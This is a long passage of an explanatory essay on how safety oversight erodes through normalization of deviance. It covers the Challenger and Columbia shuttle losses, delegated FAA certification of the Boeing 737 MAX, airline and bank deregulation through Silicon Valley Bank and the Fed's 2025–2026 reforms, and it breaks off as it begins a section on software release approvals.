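The ring that never sealed was in the joint between the booster and its nozzle, so managers put no constraint on the joints between segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that if his analysis had failed for one joint, he should at least have doubted it for the other.

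One of the safety checks was causing damage. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to make sure they would hold. In 1984 NASA officially raised the test pressure, and the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Engineers had found one damaged segment joint in the first nine flights, and they found damage on more than half of the flights after that. Both Thiokol and NASA knew that the higher pressure made holes, but they kept the higher pressure because it proved the rings had sealed.

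Vaughan's term for what happened is normalization of deviance. In *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan (2006) explains that accepting the first burned ring set a precedent. Engineers then calculated a margin that covered the damage they had seen and allowed for more. A damaged flight was often followed by a clean one, so they thought they had fixed the problem. When something worse happened, they blamed unusual conditions that seemed unlikely to recur, such as a record cold spell. Eventually they saw damage so often that they took it as a sign that the booster was working as predicted.

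### Why nobody stopped it

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) draws on Vaughan and other safety researchers to list four mechanisms behind this kind of drift: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakened independent oversight. All four were present before the Challenger accident.

NASA had promoted the Shuttle as a cheap and routine way to reach space, and declared it "operational" in 1982 after only four test flights. In 1985 it was planning to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, but the commission found that the nine flights that year had already strained NASA's staff. Some contract workers at the launch site worked at least 72 hours a week.

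The 24 safe flights before Challenger were weak evidence that the Shuttle was as safe as managers believed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% on the engineers' estimate and almost 100% on the managers', so the perfect record did little to show which was right. Feynman compared relying on past success to playing Russian roulette, with NASA lowering its standards "because we got away with it last time."

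Structural secrecy means the division of labor keeps safety information from the people who need it, without anyone hiding it. In February 1985 Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the burned rings reached NASA headquarters as a single chart that didn't mention temperature. Nobody at Marshall told the senior officials in Houston or Washington about the launch constraint or the six waivers, though a NASA rule required it.

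NASA had also dropped a broader reporting rule, which until 1983 required Marshall to tell Houston about problems with any flight-critical hardware. The director of safety at NASA's Houston center then proposed limiting the rule to parts that different projects shared, and program managers agreed. He later told the commission that he had been trying to streamline the system because the old requirements were not productive for an operational Shuttle. Calling the Shuttle operational made the reports look like paperwork, even to a safety official, although it had not become safe enough to make them useless.

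Independent oversight had weakened too. NASA cut safety staff at Marshall and headquarters as the number of flights rose, and Marshall's safety office reported to the director in charge of developing the hardware. Nobody invited a safety representative to the meeting about whether to launch Challenger.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters predicted that the temperature at the Florida launch site would fall well below freezing overnight. That evening 34 people in Florida, Alabama and Utah joined a teleconference. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier launch. Roger Boisjoly, their seal specialist, said that using a cold ring was like trying to push a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. NASA officials asked him to quantify the danger, and he couldn't.

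George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, though he said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. According to Boisjoly, one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation, and nobody on the call objected when NASA asked for other views.

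Lund later told the commission: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Normally Thiokol had to prove that it was ready, and nobody had changed that rule. Lund said he noticed the reversal only days later.

The engineers had better evidence than they realized. The managers compared only the flights with damaged segment joints, which had launched at 53°F to 75°F, and saw no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, against three of 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be less than 1 in 250. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F. The launch director and three other senior officials told the commission they had never heard of Thiokol's objection.

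### Drift or a gamble?

Vaughan argues that continuing to fly the shuttle made sense to the people involved in the Challenger disaster, who had followed every procedure. She thinks the common explanation, that managers weighed the danger against the schedule and decided to take the chance, is wrong in this case. Sociologists call that explanation the "amoral calculator" view. The engineers who objected had also accepted earlier flights. Boisjoly had warned his bosses in July 1985 that a failed joint could kill a crew, but he told the commission that he was comfortable flying at normal temperatures.

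Vaughan's account fits the four years of burned rings better than it fits the last half hour of the teleconference. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave in to please a major customer, against the views of their own engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told NASA that night that he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. He could see that the launch was a gamble, and so could the people he told.

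If the managers were gamblers, NASA could fix the problem by replacing them. If the organization had drifted, new managers would probably drift too.

### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the Space Shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

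Foam had been hitting Shuttles since the first flight in 1981. NASA had always planned to replace some damaged heat tiles after every mission, so it treated the foam strikes as a maintenance issue. Vaughan, who worked for the accident board, notes that engineers had written worried memos about the O-rings but none about the foam. Some engineers became alarmed during Columbia's 16-day flight and asked for satellite pictures of the wing. Managers blocked the request because the engineers hadn't gone through the proper channels, and once again the engineers had to prove that the Shuttle was unsafe.

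The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) also looked at where the pressure had come from. Its figures, quoted in *Understanding Columbia and Fixing NASA*, show that NASA's budget lost 13% of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002. NASA's leaders kept nearly all their programs and tried to become more efficient under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper." The Shuttle lost 40% of its budget and workforce in the 1990s, according to Warwick, a reporter for Flight International. After Challenger, the commission had called for a safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. NASA created the office without that authority, and the programs still funded the local safety teams that checked them.

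In a summary published by Spaceflight Now, the board called NASA's management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam." NASA had classified foam as a maintenance problem more than ten years before the budget cuts, so the cuts can't be the whole explanation, but they made it less likely that anyone would reopen the question. The board recommended an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and waivers.

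### Boeing's engineers, acting for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, must certify a new airliner before airlines can fly it. The FAA has never had enough specialists to check everything, so for decades it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers to approve some of the work on its behalf. In 2005 it adopted a system that let the manufacturers choose and manage these engineers. Supporters argued that this would cut delays and free FAA staff for the riskiest questions. Congress pushed for more delegation in 2012 and in October 2018.

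The FAA had a real reason to delegate. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. But delegation could require Boeing employees to slow down their own employer's project.

In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to the more fuel-efficient Airbus A320neo. Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737, an aircraft from the 1960s, because this was quicker and cheaper than designing a new plane. Barkett and colleagues note that keeping the 737 also spared airlines the cost of simulator training, as long as the new version, the 737 MAX, handled like the old one. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed that training.

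The new engines tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. At first, MCAS switched on only if one sensor showed the nose pointing too high and another detected unusually strong forces on the plane. It could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights showed handling problems at low speed, Boeing removed the force requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also switch on repeatedly. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single broken sensor could set it off.

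Under the FAA's rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Boeing didn't classify a false MCAS activation as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. It also got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in the same way. The two crashes killed 346 people.

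The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published the results of an 18-month investigation in September 2020. They found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of the MCAS flight-control software in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, and none of them told the agency.

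The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers. The engineers wanted better protection for the 737 MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, and they objected to weaker lightning protection on another Boeing plane, the 787. These cases are good evidence that the FAA had grown too close to Boeing, but neither involved MCAS, so they don't show that managers ignored a warning about it. Most of the FAA's engineers didn't know how powerful MCAS had become.

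Drift explains the gradual growth of MCAS well, but it doesn't explain everything. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It took a calculated risk by letting the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian plane crashed three months later.

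In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say over which Boeing employees could act on its behalf. The agency had already taken back the job of issuing a safety certificate for each new MAX, and it returned part of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

### The airlines after 1978

Congress has also removed some aviation rules without an obvious loss of safety. For forty years the Civil Aeronautics Board had decided which routes airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out those powers and, at the end of 1984, the board itself. The FAA kept its safety rules. Opponents worried that airlines competing on price would spend less on maintenance and training.

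Alfred Kahn, the economist who had run the board and pushed for deregulation, later wrote that the accident rate from 1979 to 1990 was 20% to 45% below its earlier average, depending on the measure. Accidents had already been getting rarer for decades as aircraft improved, so deregulation probably didn't cause the decline, but it didn't stop it either.

The opponents had some reason to worry about money. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially the smaller ones. Many towns also lost their big jets to commuter airlines, which flew small planes under looser safety rules until the FAA tightened them in the 1990s. US airlines then went almost 16 years without a major crash, until a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. That record excludes the two MAX crashes because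 foreign airlines were flying the planes, although the FAA had certified the MAX.

The route and fare rules weren't there to prevent crashes, so Congress could drop them without working out a replacement safeguard. Delegated certification also left the FAA's safety standards in place, but it changed who checked that manufacturers met them.

### What drift theory can't do

Barkett and colleagues go on to apply the four mechanisms to AI companies, but they acknowledge that well-documented disasters like these can't show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in all five industries it covered, including nuclear power, healthcare and rail. If drift is that common, finding it in an organization is weak evidence that a disaster is coming.

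The Air Force's Titan III rocket, the model for the Shuttle's boosters, had only one O-ring in each joint. In ground tests, gas regularly broke through the putty and reached the O-ring. Engineers accepted this, and by March 1984 Titan had flown more than a thousand of these joints without a failure. Those engineers are not usually accused of normalizing deviance. George Morefield, the engineer who described this record to Mulloy, also told him he thought the Shuttle's joint was more likely to fail.

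Vaughan warns against judging these decisions with hindsight. Parts of the Shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, and NASA did ground the fleet for some problems, such as a cracked fuel duct. Someone who knew the theory in 1985 could have listed many anomalies that NASA had come to accept, but the theory wouldn't have given them a reason to start with the O-rings.

Engineers also have good reasons to change limits, because testing sometimes shows that a part is stronger than they thought. They can more easily tell whether a change reflects learning or drift if they write down beforehand how much damage they expect and what they will do if they find more. In February 1985 Thiokol predicted that gas would burn no more than 0.070 inches into the first ring of a nozzle joint. A ring that engineers examined that June had burned more than twice as deep, so they could see at the time that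 the prediction was wrong.

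## Financial modernization and bank supervision, from 1996 to 2026

Nobody can measure a bank's safety margin as directly as Thiokol's engineers could measure how far gas had burned into a rubber ring. The margin depends on what the bank's loans and investments would be worth in a really bad year, which may come only once in a generation. By the time Congress dropped the main banking limits of the 1930s, few people working in finance had lived through the events that led to them.

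Thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, and many people lost their savings. Congress responded with the Banking Act of 1933, which created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to repay depositors when a bank fails. Four sections of the act, usually called Glass-Steagall, separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which sell and trade shares and bonds. The Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* explains that the debate since then has been less about banning risky business than about whether a firm that holds insured deposits should be allowed to do it. If the firm fails because of its losses, the insurance fund may have to repay its depositors.

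### The rules of 1933 become relics

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was calling these limits "outdated" by the 1980s. Buttarazzi and Ferrara (1988), in *The Senate's New Banking Bill*, pointed out that big companies had begun selling their own bonds instead of borrowing from banks, and that Glass-Steagall kept banks out of that business. In Bozeman's terms, this was a good rule gone bad. Michel (2016), also writing for Heritage, argued in *The Glass–Steagall Act* that the rule was bad from the start, because Congress had found very little evidence in 1933 for separating the two kinds of bank.

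The FDIC (1995), which insured the deposits, partly agreed. In June 1995 it told Congress that the limits no longer served "a useful public purpose", but it supported repeal only if Congress also protected the insurance funds. It added that history showed banks needed "adequate safeguards" when they moved into new business.

In 1996 Congress passed the Economic Growth and Regulatory Paperwork Reduction Act, which required bank regulators to review their rules at least once every ten years and ask for comments on which were "outdated, unnecessary, or unduly burdensome". Bankers had a strong incentive to comment, but most of the depositors and taxpayers who would bear the losses if a useful rule were removed didn't know about the reviews.

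The first big review began in June 2003. In a press release, the FDIC (2003) quoted its chairman, Don Powell, promising to remove "antiquated" rules and "cut through some of the red tape". Vice chairman John Reich, a former community banker who led the review, said that bankers complained to regulators most often about regulatory burden, and he called on them to help improve the process.

The FDIC's annual report for that year included the chainsaw photograph. According to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), it showed Reich, Office of Thrift Supervision director James Gilleran and three banking industry representatives attacking a stack of regulations bound in red tape. ProPublica identifies Gilleran as the one with the chainsaw.

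Gilleran's office supervised savings and loans, which mainly made mortgages. Its budget came from fees paid by the institutions it supervised, and a bank that disliked its regulator could switch to another. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the American central bank) from 1987 to 2006, defended letting banks choose their regulator because he thought it kept any one regulator from becoming too rigid. ProPublica reports that Gilleran's office called its banks "customers", and that they included Washington Mutual, Countrywide and IndyMac. Reich was running the office when IndyMac failed in July 2008 and when Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history two months later.

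Many bankers admired Gilleran. When he left in 2005, American Banker's *Split Decision on an Activist OTS Director* quoted one banker who thought Gilleran had saved the agency. The review led mostly to modest changes, such as less frequent examinations for small, healthy banks, so the photograph is poor evidence that it did much damage. The photograph is better evidence of what regulators thought their job was. Richard Spillenkothen, a former Fed director of bank supervision, told the commission that supervisors knew others might see early, forceful action as "overly-intrusive, burdensome, and heavy-handed".

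Glass-Steagall had been weakening since the 1980s, as the Fed let banks own securities firms if restricted business brought in only a small share of those firms' revenue. Edward Yingling of the American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby, said that the banks had "knocked so many holes in the walls" that their competitors came to negotiate. In 1998 Citicorp, a bank, merged with Travelers, an insurance and securities company. The new Citigroup had up to five years to sell much of Travelers unless Congress changed the law.

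Congress changed the law in November 1999 with the Financial Services Modernization Act, also called the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Supporters expected bigger firms with a wider mix of business to be safer, more convenient for customers and better able to compete with foreign banks. Opponents warned of another crash like the one in 1929.

The act also tried to spare banks duplicate examinations. The Fed would supervise each combined company as a whole, but it had to rely "to the fullest extent possible" on other agencies' reports on its parts. Two agencies asking for the same records is red tape, but Greenspan's successor, Ben Bernanke, told the commission that the arrangement made it hard for any regulator to see all the risks in a large firm.

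### Brooksley Born and the derivatives market

A derivative is a contract whose payout depends on something else, such as an interest rate, the price of wheat or whether a company repays its debts. Until the early 1990s American law required most derivatives to trade on exchanges under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small federal agency. In 1993 the CFTC exempted many over-the-counter derivatives, which large firms negotiated privately. Several scandals and large losses followed, and in 1994 Congress's auditors warned that this market could endanger the financial system.

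Brooksley Born, a lawyer who became the CFTC's chair in 1996, decided to ask whether the exemption still made sense. In May 1998 the agency published a "concept release" that proposed no rule but invited comments on whether the market needed one. Before it came out, Lawrence Summers, then the deputy Treasury secretary, reportedly phoned her. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, he said 13 bankers in his office were predicting the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead.

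Her opponents had one serious argument. The law required futures to trade on exchanges, so if the CFTC decided that private contracts were futures, courts might refuse to enforce them, and firms on the losing side could walk away. Even asking whether the contracts were futures created some doubt. But Congress could have removed that doubt by declaring the contracts valid, without also exempting the market from oversight.

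Greenspan told Congress in July 1998 that regulating private derivatives deals between professionals was "unnecessary" beyond the existing checks on dealers. Two months later Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, nearly collapsed. It had less than $5 billion in capital and held derivatives with a notional amount of $1.25 trillion. The notional amount is the sum used to calculate payments, and is far more than anyone could lose. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that the failure would spread and got 14 of the fund's trading partners to rescue it. A few weeks later, Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from regulating the contracts.

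Born left the CFTC in 1999. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. Jickling (2003) describes it as the most significant change to futures law in 25 years. The act removed over-the-counter derivatives from the CFTC's oversight and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them.

*Deregulation* (Born, 2011) reports that the over-the-counter derivatives market had grown more than sevenfold by June 2008, to a notional $672.6 trillion. The insurer AIG had sold $79 billion of credit default swaps, which promise to pay if a borrower defaults, on risky mortgage securities. AIG set aside no reserves because it thought it would never have to pay. When its trading partners demanded collateral it didn't have, the government committed more than $180 billion to save it.

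Born lost the 1998 argument and later served on the crisis commission, so she is hardly a neutral witness. The government eventually recovered its money from AIG with a profit, and AIG had also lost heavily on a securities lending business unrelated to swaps. Still, Born had asked about the lack of capital and information in this market before the crisis, and Congress responded by taking away her agency's authority to pursue the question.

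### Why the rules seemed redundant

People who wanted looser rules usually argued that other checks on banks now did the regulators' job, not that banks were harmless. A bank's owners lose money if it fails, so they have reason to control its risks, and its lenders have reason to check those risks. Greenspan said in 1997 that "no market is ever truly unregulated", and that the real question was whether government made this private regulation stronger or weaker. The Fed's vice chairman, Roger Ferguson, later praised improvements in how large banks measured risk.

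That can be a good reason to drop a safeguard, but here it depended on the banks' models being good enough. A standard model of the time used price movements from the past few years to estimate a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. After a long calm, the estimate would be low, making the bank look safe enough to take on more risk. The estimate gave little indication of how large the losses would be on the worst days.

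Two partners at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had won the Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing derivatives, and the fund's lenders included Merrill Lynch and JP Morgan. The fund lost most of its capital after Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August 1998. A government working group concluded in 1999 that the fund and its trading partners had underestimated how likely markets around the world were to run into trouble at the same time. But the group also warned against overreacting, and Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan took the episode as proof that the financial system could absorb shocks.

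Owners' self-interest is also a limited safeguard, because they can lose only what they have put in. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock and bond markets, let the largest investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. By 2007, on one measure, some had only $1 of capital for every $40 of assets, so a fall of less than 3% in the assets' value would wipe out the owners, and others would bear any further losses. In October 2008 Greenspan told Congress that he had been wrong to trust banks to protect their own shareholders.

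### The commission and its critics

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to explain the collapse. Its ten members interviewed more than 700 witnesses and reported in January 2011. The six members appointed by Democrats concluded that the crisis had been avoidable, and that more than thirty years of deregulation and trust in self-regulation had "stripped away key safeguards". But they also rejected the claim that regulators had lacked power, finding that in many areas regulators had plenty and chose not to use it.

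Its main example was the Fed. Since 1994 the Fed had been authorized to set standards for every mortgage lender in the country, and its own staff, among others, had told it that lenders were ignoring whether borrowers could repay. Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, pressed for tougher rules. Sheila Bair, then a Treasury official, later said that in 2000 or 2001 a simple requirement to document borrowers' income could have done a lot of good. The Fed's general counsel, Scott Alvarez, explained to the commission why it had held back: "The mind-set was there should be no regulation". The Fed did not use its authority until July 2008, when the housing market was already collapsing.

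Meanwhile, the SEC let firms sell securities quickly through a procedure called shelf registration. A firm filed one general prospectus and then a short supplement for each new batch. Between 2003 and 2007, firms issued $4 trillion of mortgage-backed securities. An SEC disclosure official admitted that the agency hadn't reviewed the supplements, which described the loans behind the securities.

All four Republican appointees dissented. Peter Wallison wrote that "no significant deregulation of financial institutions occurred in the last 30 years", pointing to a 1991 law that had tightened bank rules considerably. He blamed government policies that encouraged lending to people who couldn't afford the loans. The other three argued that the commission's account was too focused on the United States, because European countries with different rules had also had housing bubbles and bank failures.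 At a U.S. Senate hearing, Richard Shelby, the Senate banking committee's senior Republican, called the report "a missed opportunity".

Michel (2016), in *The Myth of Financial Market Deregulation*, went further than Wallison and said that American financial rules had not shrunk substantially in over a century. This may well be true of the volume of rules, but a rulebook can grow while the riskiest business moves outside it, as derivatives did, or while supervisors stop enforcing it. William Black, a former savings and loan regulator, made the second point against Wallison in *Wallison and the three "des"*, which lists "desupervision" and "de facto decriminalization" alongside deregulation.

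The critics have a stronger argument about Glass-Steagall. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had remained investment banks, Washington Mutual and Countrywide were mortgage lenders, and AIG was an insurer. None of them needed the 1999 repeal to do what ruined them. Even under the old law, commercial banks could buy mortgage securities. The other side's best example is Citigroup, which needed $45 billion from the government. Its former co-chief executive John Reed told the commission that the old separation would have made a catastrophic failure less likely. But Citigroup had needed the 1999 act mainly to keep its insurance business, most of which it had sold by 2005.

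Of the two modernization acts, the one on derivatives is therefore more likely to have made the crisis worse. The Fed's refusal to set mortgage standards, which required no repeal of any law, probably mattered more than either act.

### Silicon Valley Bank

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the Fed to apply stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These included regular stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession. A bank slightly above the cutoff had little in common with JPMorgan Chase, which had more than $2 trillion. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked the Senate to raise the cutoff. He said his bank, which then had about $40 billion, didn't pose the kind of risk that the rule was meant for.

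In May 2018 Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. It raised the asset threshold for stricter Fed supervision to $250 billion and let the Fed decide what to require of banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed then "tailored" its rules, loosening them for most of those banks.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, who had more cash than they could spend during the boom of 2020 and 2021. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. About 94% of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on FDIC insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds, which were almost certain to be repaid but would lose value if interest rates rose. A ten-year bond that pays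 1.5% a year is worth about 80 cents on the dollar once investors can get 4% elsewhere. By the end of 2022, the bonds the bank meant to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, and it had about $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules let it ignore the loss unless it sold the bonds.

As start-ups ran short of money in 2022, they drew down their deposits at Silicon Valley Bank. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and, according to the bank's managers, were about to withdraw another $100 billion. California's bank regulator closed the bank on March 10. The government guaranteed all the deposits, and the FDIC initially estimated the cost at about $20 billion.

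The Fed had been the bank's main federal supervisor, and its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, led a review of what had gone wrong. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review, the bank's managers were the first cause. When the bank's own tests showed too much risk, the managers changed the assumptions to make the results look better, and they dropped hedges against rising interest rates. Greenspan had trusted this kind of private risk management, and it had failed at a bank that its supervisors had rated satisfactory.

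The examiners had found plenty of problems. They had issued 54 formal findings since 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank failed, not counting four about consumer protection. The Federal Reserve lists them all, and sorting them by subject gives this:

| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Computer systems, data and security | 13 |
| Liquidity (having cash ready when customers want it) | 6 |
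| Board, internal audit and risk management | 3 |
| Lending procedures and loan losses | 3 |
| Vendors and other outside firms | 2 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Interest rate risk | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

The bank failed because of rising interest rates and a shortage of cash, but only seven of the 31 findings concerned either. The one finding on interest rates came in November 2022, four months before the failure, although examiners had noticed weaknesses in that area in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

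When Barr's team asked the staff why they had been so slow, the staff repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks, to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion, and to show that they had given the bank due process. "There was no formal or specific policy that required this", the review says. The staff had learned to work this way from internal discussions and from watching their superiors, mostly under Randal Quarles, who was in charge of supervision from 2017 to 2021. Similarly, Lund, the Thiokol engineer, had to prove that Challenger wasn't ready even though nobody had changed the rule he worked under.

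The review gives examples. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect an agreement requiring it to fix its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it. That autumn a new team of examiners considered rating the bank's governance as deficient but decided they didn't yet have enough evidence, since the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. The downgrade came in August 2022 and should normally have led to an informal enforcement action, in this case a written agreement to fix the problems, but officials were still drafting it when the bank failed.

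The Fed's supervision staff also shrank by 3% from 2016 to 2022, while the assets of American banks grew by 37%. The hours examiners spent on Silicon Valley Bank fell between 2017 and 2019, while the bank was growing fast. Some examiners held back as its assets neared $100 billion because senior officials didn't want them to apply the big-bank rules early.

Most of the evidence about pressure comes from interviews after the failure with people who had reason to blame their superiors, and the review says the effect is "difficult to judge". The Fed's inspector general, reporting in September 2023, focused more on how supervisors had handled the bank's growth and its dependence on one kind of customer. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, said examiners had spent their time on paperwork and missed the interest rate risk. Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed at the time, has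 also said that supervision focused too much on process.

The table supports these critics, but both accounts can be true. An examiner who needs strong proof before acting will find it easier to cite a missing policy document than to tell a profitable bank that its business model is dangerous. Pressure to prove everything may therefore have led to more findings about process.

The effect of the 2018 law is less clear. The review estimated that raising the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion delayed that supervision by at least three years. It also estimated that under the old liquidity rule the bank would have been about 9% short of the required cash and safe bonds in December 2022, which might have forced it to act sooner. But that rule was designed for a month of heavy withdrawals, and the bank was about to lose most of its deposits in two days. The old rules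 also would not have made it count the losses on bonds it was holding to maturity. The Fed's 2022 stress test assumed a recession with interest rates near zero, so the bank would probably have looked healthy in it. According to the review, stricter rules would have made the bank more resilient but might not have saved it.

### Capital rules and supervision in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Barr proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors or the FDIC lose anything. The proposal would have implemented the last part of Basel III, an international agreement made after the 2008 crisis, in American law. Banks campaigned against it with television advertisements. In 2024 the Fed reduced the proposed increase to 9% for the very largest banks, but it never finished the rule.

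Michelle Bowman, a former community banker who had called for a more independent inquiry into the Silicon Valley Bank failure, took over from Barr as vice chair for supervision in June 2025. That year regulators relaxed a limit on how much the largest banks can borrow relative to their capital. The change lowered the capital required at their deposit-taking subsidiaries by more than $200 billion, but lowered it by less than 2% at the parent companies, so most of the freed capital had to stay within each group. Bowman also planned to cut the Fed's supervision staff in Washington by about 30%.

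Republicans in Congress wanted more. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Andy Barr (no relation to Michael), the subcommittee's chairman, complained at a House hearing that the United States made banks hold more capital than other countries did. Nearly all the Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee signed a letter in December asking for rules that didn't unnecessarily restrict lending, according to the committee's *Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules* (2025).

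Bowman (2026) set out her reasons to the House in June, arguing that strict rules had pushed lending to firms that don't face comparable ones. Banks made about 60% of American mortgages in 2008 and about 35% in 2023. New capital proposals, published in March 2026, would match requirements more closely to risk and remove overlaps. Her staff had reviewed all outstanding findings against banks and found that many concerned procedures or documents rather than any threat to the bank. Others had applied the practices of the biggest banks to much smaller ones.

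The point about mortgages is sound, because a safeguard that drives a risky business out of sight may protect nobody. Many of the firms at the center of the 2008 crisis weren't ordinary banks either. The pattern she described in the findings was much the same as the one in Silicon Valley Bank's list.

Her remedy fits that case less well. The Fed and other agencies proposed to revise the ratings that examiners give every bank, replacing "subjective management assessments with measurable factors". In August 2022 examiners lowered Silicon Valley Bank's management rating to less than satisfactory, and lowered its overall rating as well. Its ratings for capital, asset quality, earnings and sensitivity to interest rates stayed satisfactory until it failed. The rating closest to the truth was a judgment about the bank's managers. Better measurements might also have caught the problem if they had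 included the losses on its bonds and the share of uninsured deposits.

On September 30, 2026, the Fed voted 6 to 1 to change its stress tests (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It said the changes would make the tests more open and less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks had long complained that their capital requirements jumped for reasons they couldn't see or challenge. Banks and the public can now comment each year on the hypothetical recessions and the models, and the Fed will average each bank's results over two years. But averaging also delays the full increase in a bank's requirement when it takes on more risk. If its losses in the test rise from 3% to 5% of its assets, the first year's requirement reflects a loss of only 4%. A bank that knows the scenario in advance can also arrange its investments to do well in it.

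Michael Barr, who stayed on as a governor, became the best-known opponent of this program inside the Fed. He argued in speeches in 2025 that regulators tend to loosen rules in good times, when the dangers are hardest to see, and that limiting what examiners can criticize would stop them from acting before a problem shows up in a bank's accounts. Democrats in Congress, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, said that banks would use the freed capital to pay shareholders instead of making loans. Bowman answered that the system was sound because banks had strong capital and loan delinquencies were within their historical range. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because supervisors had also rated Silicon Valley Bank's capital satisfactory before it failed.

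According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), Bowman told Congress on December 1 that the Fed expected to finalize the main capital rules shortly, but gave no date. The Fed also planned to adjust its dollar thresholds every five years, because some had stayed the same for four decades while prices and the economy grew. Those thresholds were out of date, since a small bank could cross one without becoming riskier. But Silicon Valley Bank crossed the $100 billion threshold by roughly tripling in size in two years, and adjusting for inflation would not have kept it below it.

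## Software release: when removing approval steps was right and when it was not

Software is one of the few fields where people have removed a safeguard and been able to measure the effects. A large company may change its software hundreds of times a day, and its engineers usually know within hours if a change has broken something. Bank supervisors, by contrast, may wait decades to learn whether loosening a rule was a mistake.

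Until the 2000s most companies released new software a few times a year at most. Programmers wrote code for months, and then a separate team tested it for weeks. Managers approved it, and another team installed it, often at night or over a weekend. This caution made sense when customers got their software on disks, because a company had no easy way to correct a mistake after the disks had shipped.

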